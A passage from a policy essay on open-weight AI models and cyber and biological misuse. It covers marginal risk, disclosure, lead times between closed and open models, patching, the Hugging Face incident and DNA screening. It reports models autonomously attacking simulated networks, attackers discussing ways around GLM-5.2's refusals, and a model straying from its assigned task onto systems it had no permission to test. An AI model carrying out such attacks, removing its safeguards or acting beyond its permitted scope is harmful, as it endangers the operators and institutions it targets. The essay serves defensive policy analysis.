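Hong and colleagues compared people with AI with people who had the internet, and not with people who had nothing. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that debates about open models should always make such a comparison. They define marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already allow. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarises the steps they propose:

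1. Say who the attacker is and what he would do.
2. Assess the existing risk without open models.
3. Assess the existing defences.
4. Give evidence of the risk that open models add.
5. Ask how hard it would be to defend against that addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied this to seven kinds of misuse, including hacking, biological weapons and scams, and found that most earlier studies hadn't clearly assessed the marginal risk. They thought this risk was low in some cases, such as using models to find software flaws automatically, because people already had experience with earlier tools.

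This is the right question to ask about individual findings as well as whole models. A new way past GLM-5.3's refusals would teach attackers nothing about that model's attack skills, since it refused none of Irregular's scenarios. But the answers from 2024 are out of date for hacking, because open models can now carry out some simulated attacks on their own. Kapoor and colleagues said that the marginal risk would change as models and defences did.

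A more basic problem is that every release changes the baseline for the next. Wallace and colleagues judged the marginal risk of gpt-oss to be small, partly because another open model already scored about as well on most biology tests. They also warned developers to consider absolute risk, because a series of releases could push open models to a dangerous level without any one of them standing out. If each of ten releases is 7 per cent more capable than the best open model before it, the tenth is almost twice as capable as the starting model (1.07¹⁰ ≈ 1.97), even though each developer could truthfully say its own release added very little.

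Comparing open models with closed ones has a similar weakness. An open and a closed model released on the same day may help an attacker equally at first, but the closed one may help him less a week later, once its developer has responded. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that a comparison at release doesn't settle how much harm can follow, since users may get past the safeguards or fine-tune them away. It recommends agreeing in advance on what should trigger a new comparison. It also reports that most evaluations still don't measure models systematically against any baseline, two years after Kapoor and colleagues called for such measurement.

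Marginal risk is therefore most useful for narrow decisions, such as whether to publish one more method for a model that thousands of people already have. It is a poor guide for developers as a group, for much the same reason that Shevlane and Dafoe asked researchers to imagine their decision as a rule for the whole field.

### Whom to tell

The volunteer who finds a flaw in the browser can tell its maker. Someone who finds a dangerous capability in a released model can also tell the developer, which may be able to leave that capability out of its next model, but this does not change the copies people already have.

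*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposes that finders report instead to a coordinator, preferably inside the US government. The coordinator would pass important reports to "defenders", the agencies and companies able to act on the threat, to give them as much time as possible before the public hears. Defenders might fix weaknesses in likely targets, or ask the companies that rent out computing power to tighten security and keep better records.

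One of the proposal's worked examples has no patch. Someone improves an open-source tool for biological design, and the new version is significantly better at designing pathogens. Nobody can recall the tool, so the government uses the report to follow progress in the field and gradually develop countermeasures.

The proposal leaves some difficulties unsolved, several of which it describes. Experts interviewed for it said that current definitions of a dangerous capability were too vague, so whether a company reports everything or nothing might depend on how cautious it is. For some new kinds of risk, no agency is clearly responsible for responding. A US office also couldn't require Z.ai to report on its Chinese models, though it could accept reports about them from anyone.

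The secrecy also has no obvious end date, because a capability has no patch to wait for and no maker who can be given a deadline to produce one. The coordinator would have to decide how long the defenders need. Waiting helps only if attackers don't find the capability in the meantime, and they are more likely to find it the more obvious it is and the more people have the model. It would often make sense to announce an obvious capability soon, hold back the method for longer, and not publish a modified model at all.

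Besides the developer, companies that host open models can act on some reports. Kapoor and colleagues point out that these companies know which models their customers use and might work with developers to monitor that use. Telling the hosts could be worthwhile for a model as large as Kimi K3, but nearly useless for one small enough to run on a laptop.

For hacking, the most useful report may be about the software a model exploits rather than the model itself. If a tester finds that an open model can break into a network through four previously unknown flaws in ordinary software, she can report each flaw to the maker of the program that contains it. Each maker can write a patch, and each operator has a reason to install it. The model will still be able to look for other flaws after these are patched.

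## Can defenders protect the targets instead of the model?

Reporting four flaws to the makers of the affected programs protects people without changing the model. More generally, a dangerous capability does less harm when its targets become harder to attack. This has a large advantage over correcting the model, which makes outsiders safer only if the attacker switches to the corrected version. A hospital that installs a patch protects itself whether or not the attacker switches. As with the browser, the people in danger are also the ones who have to act.

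How much protecting the targets helps depends on what defenders have to build, how long it takes, who has to adopt it, and whether the model that helps attackers also helps defenders. The answers are quite different for hacking and biology.

### Making a network harder to break into

Patching is the most familiar defence, but it never ends, because a model can look for the next flaw. Cable and Black therefore think the best defence is software that resists the most common classes of flaw from the start, which they call "secure by design". The maker of the volunteer's browser could add the missing length check or rewrite that part in a programming language that checks lengths automatically. The rewrite would also prevent similar undiscovered flaws. But large programs take years to rewrite, and customers then have to replace the old version.

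An organisation that runs other people's software can't rewrite it, but it can limit what an intruder gains. It can divide its network so that a password stolen from the reception desk doesn't open the payroll system, keep backups that the network can't reach, and pay people to watch for odd activity. None of these measures requires knowing which flaw the intruder will use.

AISI's simulated company, Zero Energy, had many such protections. Help Net Security lists a separate workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and attack-detection software on each machine. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time to take control of the network, but the newer Astra models succeeded in every run they completed.

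Some of the test conditions helped the Astra models, though. A configuration error in a router let them reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines, and AISI had switched off a Windows feature that protects stored credentials, because the feature worked badly in the simulation. Nobody was monitoring the network either. The median run took 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra, which would have given an alert security team time to notice and cut the connection. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test doesn't show that a model could evade a capable security team. His agency still told organisations to revisit their risk assessments.

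Open models are weaker attackers so far. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. A network protected like Zero Energy would probably keep K3 out. But K3 did finish the simulated attack in one of ten attempts, on a network with deliberate weaknesses and no defenders. UK AISI and CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, conclude that K3 can attack small, weakly defended companies on its own once somebody gives it a way in.

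Those companies can each act on their own. If 60 of 100 hospitals divide up their networks, those 60 are safer even if the other 40 do nothing. The main exception is a break-in at a supplier, which can expose every customer whose data the supplier holds. Schneier on Security's *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* points out that many systems can't be updated and that many others could be but aren't. If the maker of a hospital's scanner has gone out of business, the hospital can disconnect the scanner from the network or accept the risk.

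### What hacking tools can teach about models

For decades, security professionals have published programs that attack computers. Metasploit, a free collection of ready-made attacks that appeared in 2003, is probably the best known. Testers run it against their company's machines, and any machine it breaks into needs a patch.

Cable and Black base their optimism about open AI models on the consensus among security professionals that such tools help defenders more than attackers, but they give no figures to support it. Security professionals can readily see how much the tools help them, but they are less able to count the break-ins that criminals couldn't have managed without the tools. Their view still deserves respect, because they also have to clean up after the break-ins.

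In one way, models should be better for defenders than tools like Metasploit, which contains attacks on known flaws and so can't show a software maker a flaw nobody has found. A model can, and the maker can run it on a program before selling it. An attacker who runs a similar model on the finished program should then find fewer flaws. According to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), Z.ai offered GLM-5.3 alongside OpenVuln, a service that uses the model to scan code for flaws.

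Open models also seem good enough for some of this work. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a test in which the security company A Security had seven models attack web applications with 14 planted flaws each. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of the flaws in every run. GLM-5.3 found 86 per cent per run and was the only model to find every flaw at least once across three runs. The five closed models, from Google, xAI and OpenAI, did no better than GLM-5.3. A Security wrote the applications for the test, so GLM-5.3 couldn't have been relying on remembered code, which it often seems to have done in Irregular's tests.

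DeepSeek's model was also by far the cheapest, at $0.81 for each confirmed flaw, compared with $9.54 to $31.85 for the closed models. Those figures leave out several costs of a full scan, and GLM-5.3 cost slightly more than the cheapest closed model. The test measured how well models exploit flaws, so the result is as encouraging to criminals as to security teams.

Both defenders and attackers have noticed GLM-5.2. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that Graphistry, a security company, called it the first open-weight model it would recommend for work close to the frontier. It also reports that hackers on Russian-language forums were discussing how easily they could get around the model's refusals.

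The history of hacking tools may be a poor guide for other reasons. In *Tipping the Scales*, Withers (2025) accepts that AI has so far helped defenders on balance, by letting them watch more systems and respond in real time, but gives three reasons why this might reverse.

Cost is one obstacle for defenders. Older security tools needed little computing power, but the best models need a lot. A defender also has to protect every system, while an attacker can choose one. AISI estimates that one long attack with GLM-5.2 costs $46. If searching a system cost the same, a company with 500 internal systems would pay $23,000 to search them all once, or $276,000 a year to search them every month, while an attacker could try one system for $46.

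This is less worrying for software that many organisations share. If the maker of a program spends $23,000 searching it for vulnerabilities and 10,000 companies use it, the search costs $2.30 per company. But each company has to pay by itself to search what it has set up for itself, such as its passwords, permissions and in-house programs, because nobody else except an attacker will search them.

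Withers also worries about speed. Many experts expected cyberattacks to play a large part in Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, but they played a modest one, partly because sophisticated attacks took months of planning and thousands of hours of work. Models that carry out whole attacks could remove that delay, which defenders have long relied on without having to create it themselves.

His remaining reason is that attackers can tolerate mistakes. A security team that runs a model on a working hospital network could shut down the hospital, so it has to proceed carefully, while a criminal may not care. In the A Security test, DeepSeek's model strayed from its assigned task on at least 4.5 per cent of leads, more than any other model. A Security's researchers thought this mattered little to attackers but was a concern for defenders, whose agents might touch systems they have no permission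 to test.

Schneier on Security predicts a more dangerous period at first, because finding and exploiting flaws seems easier than finding and fixing them. In the longer run, it predicts that defenders will have the advantage as models learn to write more secure software. That seems plausible for a browser that updates itself every few weeks, but the benefit will take much longer to reach a water plant that replaces its control system every 20 years. The consensus about hacking tools is therefore a fair guide to models only where makers maintain their software and operators install updates promptly.

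### How Hugging Face used GLM-5.2

The best-known case of an open model helping a defender is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which supporters of openness have emphasized.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that a malicious dataset exploited two weaknesses in the software that processes uploads and ran code on one of the company's machines. The intruders, a swarm of AI agents, collected passwords and keys and moved into several internal systems over a weekend. The company says they were detected by its monitoring, which uses language models to pick out real threats from routine alerts.

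The security team then had to work out what the agents had done from more than 17,000 recorded events, some of them decoys. It first sent the records to leading models through commercial services. The records were full of real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because, in Hugging Face's words, they "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". The team instead ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. This also kept the stolen credentials in the records on its own systems.

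Hugging Face did not at first name the models that had failed it. Its later report identified them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, according to Fortune (2026). Fortune also reports that OpenAI admitted a combination of its models had driven the attack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model.

This is good evidence that a defender can urgently need a model without the usual safeguards. Hugging Face advises others to prepare before an incident by choosing and testing a model they can run themselves. It also wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", and passed its complaint on to the providers.

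The Hugging Face incident is weaker evidence for publishing weights. GLM-5.2 helped the team understand the attack after other software had detected it, and Hugging Face stopped the attack by ordinary means, closing the two weaknesses, rebuilding machines and replacing credentials. The developer of a closed model could have helped by approving security teams in advance and relaxing the safeguards for them. But the team would still have had to send the attackers' data and its own stolen credentials to another company. Only running a copy of the model on its own machines avoids that. Hugging Face also has the engineers and hardware to run a large model, which a small charity under attack does not, and its business depends on open models.

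The attackers weren't using an open model, so withholding GLM-5.2 from the public wouldn't have prevented the attack and would have slowed the response.

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and crypto, said in a post quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026) that Kimi K3 had fixed 15 critical security bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had refused to work on. He also said there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. If his account of the bugs is right, models that refuse too much hinder defenders. That is a reason for closed developers to loosen their safeguards, at least for people they can identify. It would support open weights only if those developers wouldn't or couldn't loosen them.

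### Four to seven months

Defenders can also prepare before a capability becomes public. The most capable models have been closed, and their developers can give security teams access before anyone publishes a comparable model. In July 2026, AISI estimated that the leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the closed ones on cyber tasks. For models released in the first nine months of 2025, it had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months.

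AISI got these figures by finding the closed model that each open one matched and comparing their release dates. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released that February, a gap of four months. On longer simulated attacks it got about as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a gap of nearly seven months. AISI has less confidence in the result from the longer attacks because it had fewer of them. CAISI (2026) also found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 in hacking ability.

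Later estimates vary. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that NIST, the American standards agency that houses CAISI, put GLM-5.3 about four months behind. Barry's index put it six or seven months behind. The Straits Times article also reports a test by Anthropic in which GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12 per cent of attempts and Anthropic's own Mythos in 14 per cent.

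Even when open models lag by only months, the difference in ability can be large. In April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the biggest jumps AISI had seen, and AISI warned that its estimate of the lag doesn't predict how soon open models will match them. Kimi K3, released in July, took complete control of the target in none of 41 tests on known browser flaws, while the most capable models did so in 20 on average.

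Suppose a software maker gets a new closed model on the day of its release, immediately uses it to find the flaws in its own software, and takes the usual 90 days to patch them. If an open model catches up 120 days after that release, operators have 30 days to install the patches before anyone can download a model with similar attack capabilities. If it catches up after 210 days, they have 120 days. The table shows how many machines would still lack the patch when the open model arrives, if operators patch a fixed share of the remaining machines each day.

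| Share patched each day | Open model arrives after 120 days | Open model arrives after 210 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 74 per cent still exposed | 30 per cent still exposed |
| 5 per cent | 21 per cent still exposed | 0.2 per cent still exposed |

In this example, patching five times as fast protects more machines than three extra months of delay. The delay helps operators much less if they are slow to install updates, and the backlog of unfixed flaws after Project Glasswing suggests that many software makers would need more than 90 days to fix their flaws.

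The head start also goes only to those with access to the closed model, such as Glasswing's partners. Everyone else must wait for their patches, but can use the time for measures that don't need an advanced model, such as disconnecting forgotten machines from the internet, testing backups and, as Hugging Face recommends, choosing a model for emergencies. A company can do all that in four months if somebody there has the authority and the budget, but it can't replace its main software in that time.

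Open developers can also give defenders a short head start. Z.ai let vetted security partners test GLM-5.3 for two weeks before it published the weights, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Serious flaws that Anthropic reported in open-source software took two weeks to patch on average, so the partners may have had just enough time to fix what they found, but few of their customers would have installed the fixes by the time the weights were published.

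Defenders can use the months before open models catch up only once. If the lag holds, sometime in 2027 open models should match the Astra models that broke into Zero Energy, and by then closed models will probably be better still. Defenders need to have each round of protection ready sooner than the last, unless their protections hold against several generations of models.

### Amodei's doubt about biology

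July's open letter claimed that broad access helps defenders. Dario Amodei's reply, which Anthropic published on 27 July 2026, disputes that.

Some people had accused Anthropic of wanting open models banned to protect its business. Amodei denied that the company had ever advocated a ban, and called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He also argued that stopping American companies from using Chinese open models would do nothing about misuse, because would-be attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He worried most that an authoritarian government would build the most powerful AI, a risk that hardly depends on whether the weights are public. His second concern was misuse by individuals, and he thought open models might carry a higher risk of it.

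He agreed with the signatories about competition and customers' control, but thought it "at least as likely" that broad access to capabilities would help attackers more than defenders. In biology, for example, a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, whereas defending against it would be "a multi-year operational task in the best case". He cited Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that sped up COVID-19 vaccine development.

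Vaccines are a fair example of protecting the targets. Scientists published the genome of the new coronavirus in January 2020, and American regulators authorised the first vaccine that December. That was extraordinarily fast, but most of the work remained, because manufacturers had to make billions of doses and health services had to deliver them. A software company can copy a finished patch to a million machines for almost nothing, but somebody has to make, transport and inject every dose of a vaccine, and people must agree to have it.

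A model could probably shorten some of this, perhaps by helping researchers design a vaccine or interpret the results of a trial. But it can't do much to speed up the construction of a factory or the months researchers spend waiting to see whether volunteers fall ill. Attackers and defenders could therefore gain very different amounts from the same model.

| | Cyberattack | Biological attack |
|---|---|---|
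| What defenders must build | Patches, safer software, divided networks, teams that keep watch | Vaccines and treatments, early detection, checks on DNA orders |
| How long it takes | Hours to months for a patch, years for a rewrite | About a year for a first vaccine in the best recent case, longer for enough doses |
| Who must adopt it | Each operator, who gains the protection | Much of the public for a vaccine, every supplier for DNA checks |
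| Whether the model also helps defenders | Yes, it can search their software and analyse break-ins | Partly, with design and analysis |
| What the attacker needs besides the model | A computer and a connection | Materials, equipment and laboratory skill |

The last row favours the defenders in biology, and Amodei's argument depends on that advantage becoming less important. In the 2025 laboratory trial, novices with AI did no better on the three central tasks than novices without it. Amodei was writing about more capable models and an attacker who might be much better trained than those novices. The trial was too small to rule out a model replacing the skill, but nobody has shown that one can.

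Supporters of openness can fairly answer that one asymmetry in biology doesn't justify caution about hacking, where Hugging Face's team needed an open model. Most of the signatories' case for defenders was about cyberattacks. But their case is weaker in biology. Every organisation with a network has to defend against hacking, and no developer could vet them all. Far fewer laboratories design vaccines, so a closed developer could approve them one by one, and they would have less need of published weights.

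Amodei wanted to test the balance between attackers and defenders rather than assume it. He called for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, before release. A week earlier, Sacks had accused the leading closed companies of wanting the government to "eliminate their open source competition". A small developer might suspect that mandatory tests would do the same thing less directly. Amodei said less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, should be exempt. The proposal would also apply to Anthropic's own models.

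A more serious difficulty is that tests before release can measure only part of what he wants to know. They can show whether a model gives useful help with a dangerous virus, but not how quickly a country could vaccinate its people, which depends on factories and hospitals. Someone would have to study the defences separately and update the answer as the defences improved.

The tests would also have to be global, as Amodei acknowledged, since American rules don't bind Moonshot or Z.ai. He thought China might agree to limited cooperation because it is in as much danger from biological weapons as anyone else. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models it was compared with.

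### Checking DNA orders

Biological defence can begin before an outbreak. Someone who wants to make a virus from its genetic sequence normally needs DNA, and companies make DNA to order. A company can compare each order with the sequences of known dangerous organisms and refuse a suspicious one, or ask the customer who they are and what the DNA is for. This screening doesn't depend on which model the customer used or whether they removed its refusals.

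In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call for more rigorous screening of this kind because AI is making expert knowledge easier to get. They favour open models, but with stronger safeguards and release standards that tighten as models become more capable. They also want specialists in each field to lead the preparation, citing the scientific board that advises the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons on new technology as an example.

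Many DNA companies already screen orders voluntarily. In 2024 the US government adopted rules meant to make researchers with federal funding buy only from suppliers that screen, but in May 2025 the president ordered officials to revise or replace them. When screening is voluntary, a buyer whom one company refuses can try another. Screening can also miss a sequence that someone has altered or split between several orders, and laboratories can buy machines to make short pieces of DNA themselves.

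The incentives are also weaker than in computer security. A hospital that patches its network protects itself, but a DNA company that turns away a customer loses a sale and mostly protects strangers. Like the letting agency with the biased model, the company means no harm but has limited reason to act. Governments can require every supplier to screen, and they can enforce this because suppliers are identifiable businesses that can be inspected and fined, unlike anonymous people with downloaded models.

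Other defences work without anyone knowing which virus is coming. Better ventilation and air filters reduce the spread of many airborne infections, and testing sewage can reveal an outbreak before hospitals fill up. Like software that is secure by design, these defences can be built in advance, and one improvement works against many threats. But installing better ventilation and filters in most buildings would take years, so a lag of 4 to 7 months between closed and open models would achieve little by itself, even if the lag were the same in biology.

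A developer that publishes a single model file can still treat the risks of biological weapons and hacking differently. Filtering the training data seems to work better for biological weapons than for hacking, so the capability that is harder to defend against from outside the model may be the easier one to leave out of it. An attacker who gave a filtered model the right papers might still get some help from it, but he would also have to get his DNA order past the supplier.
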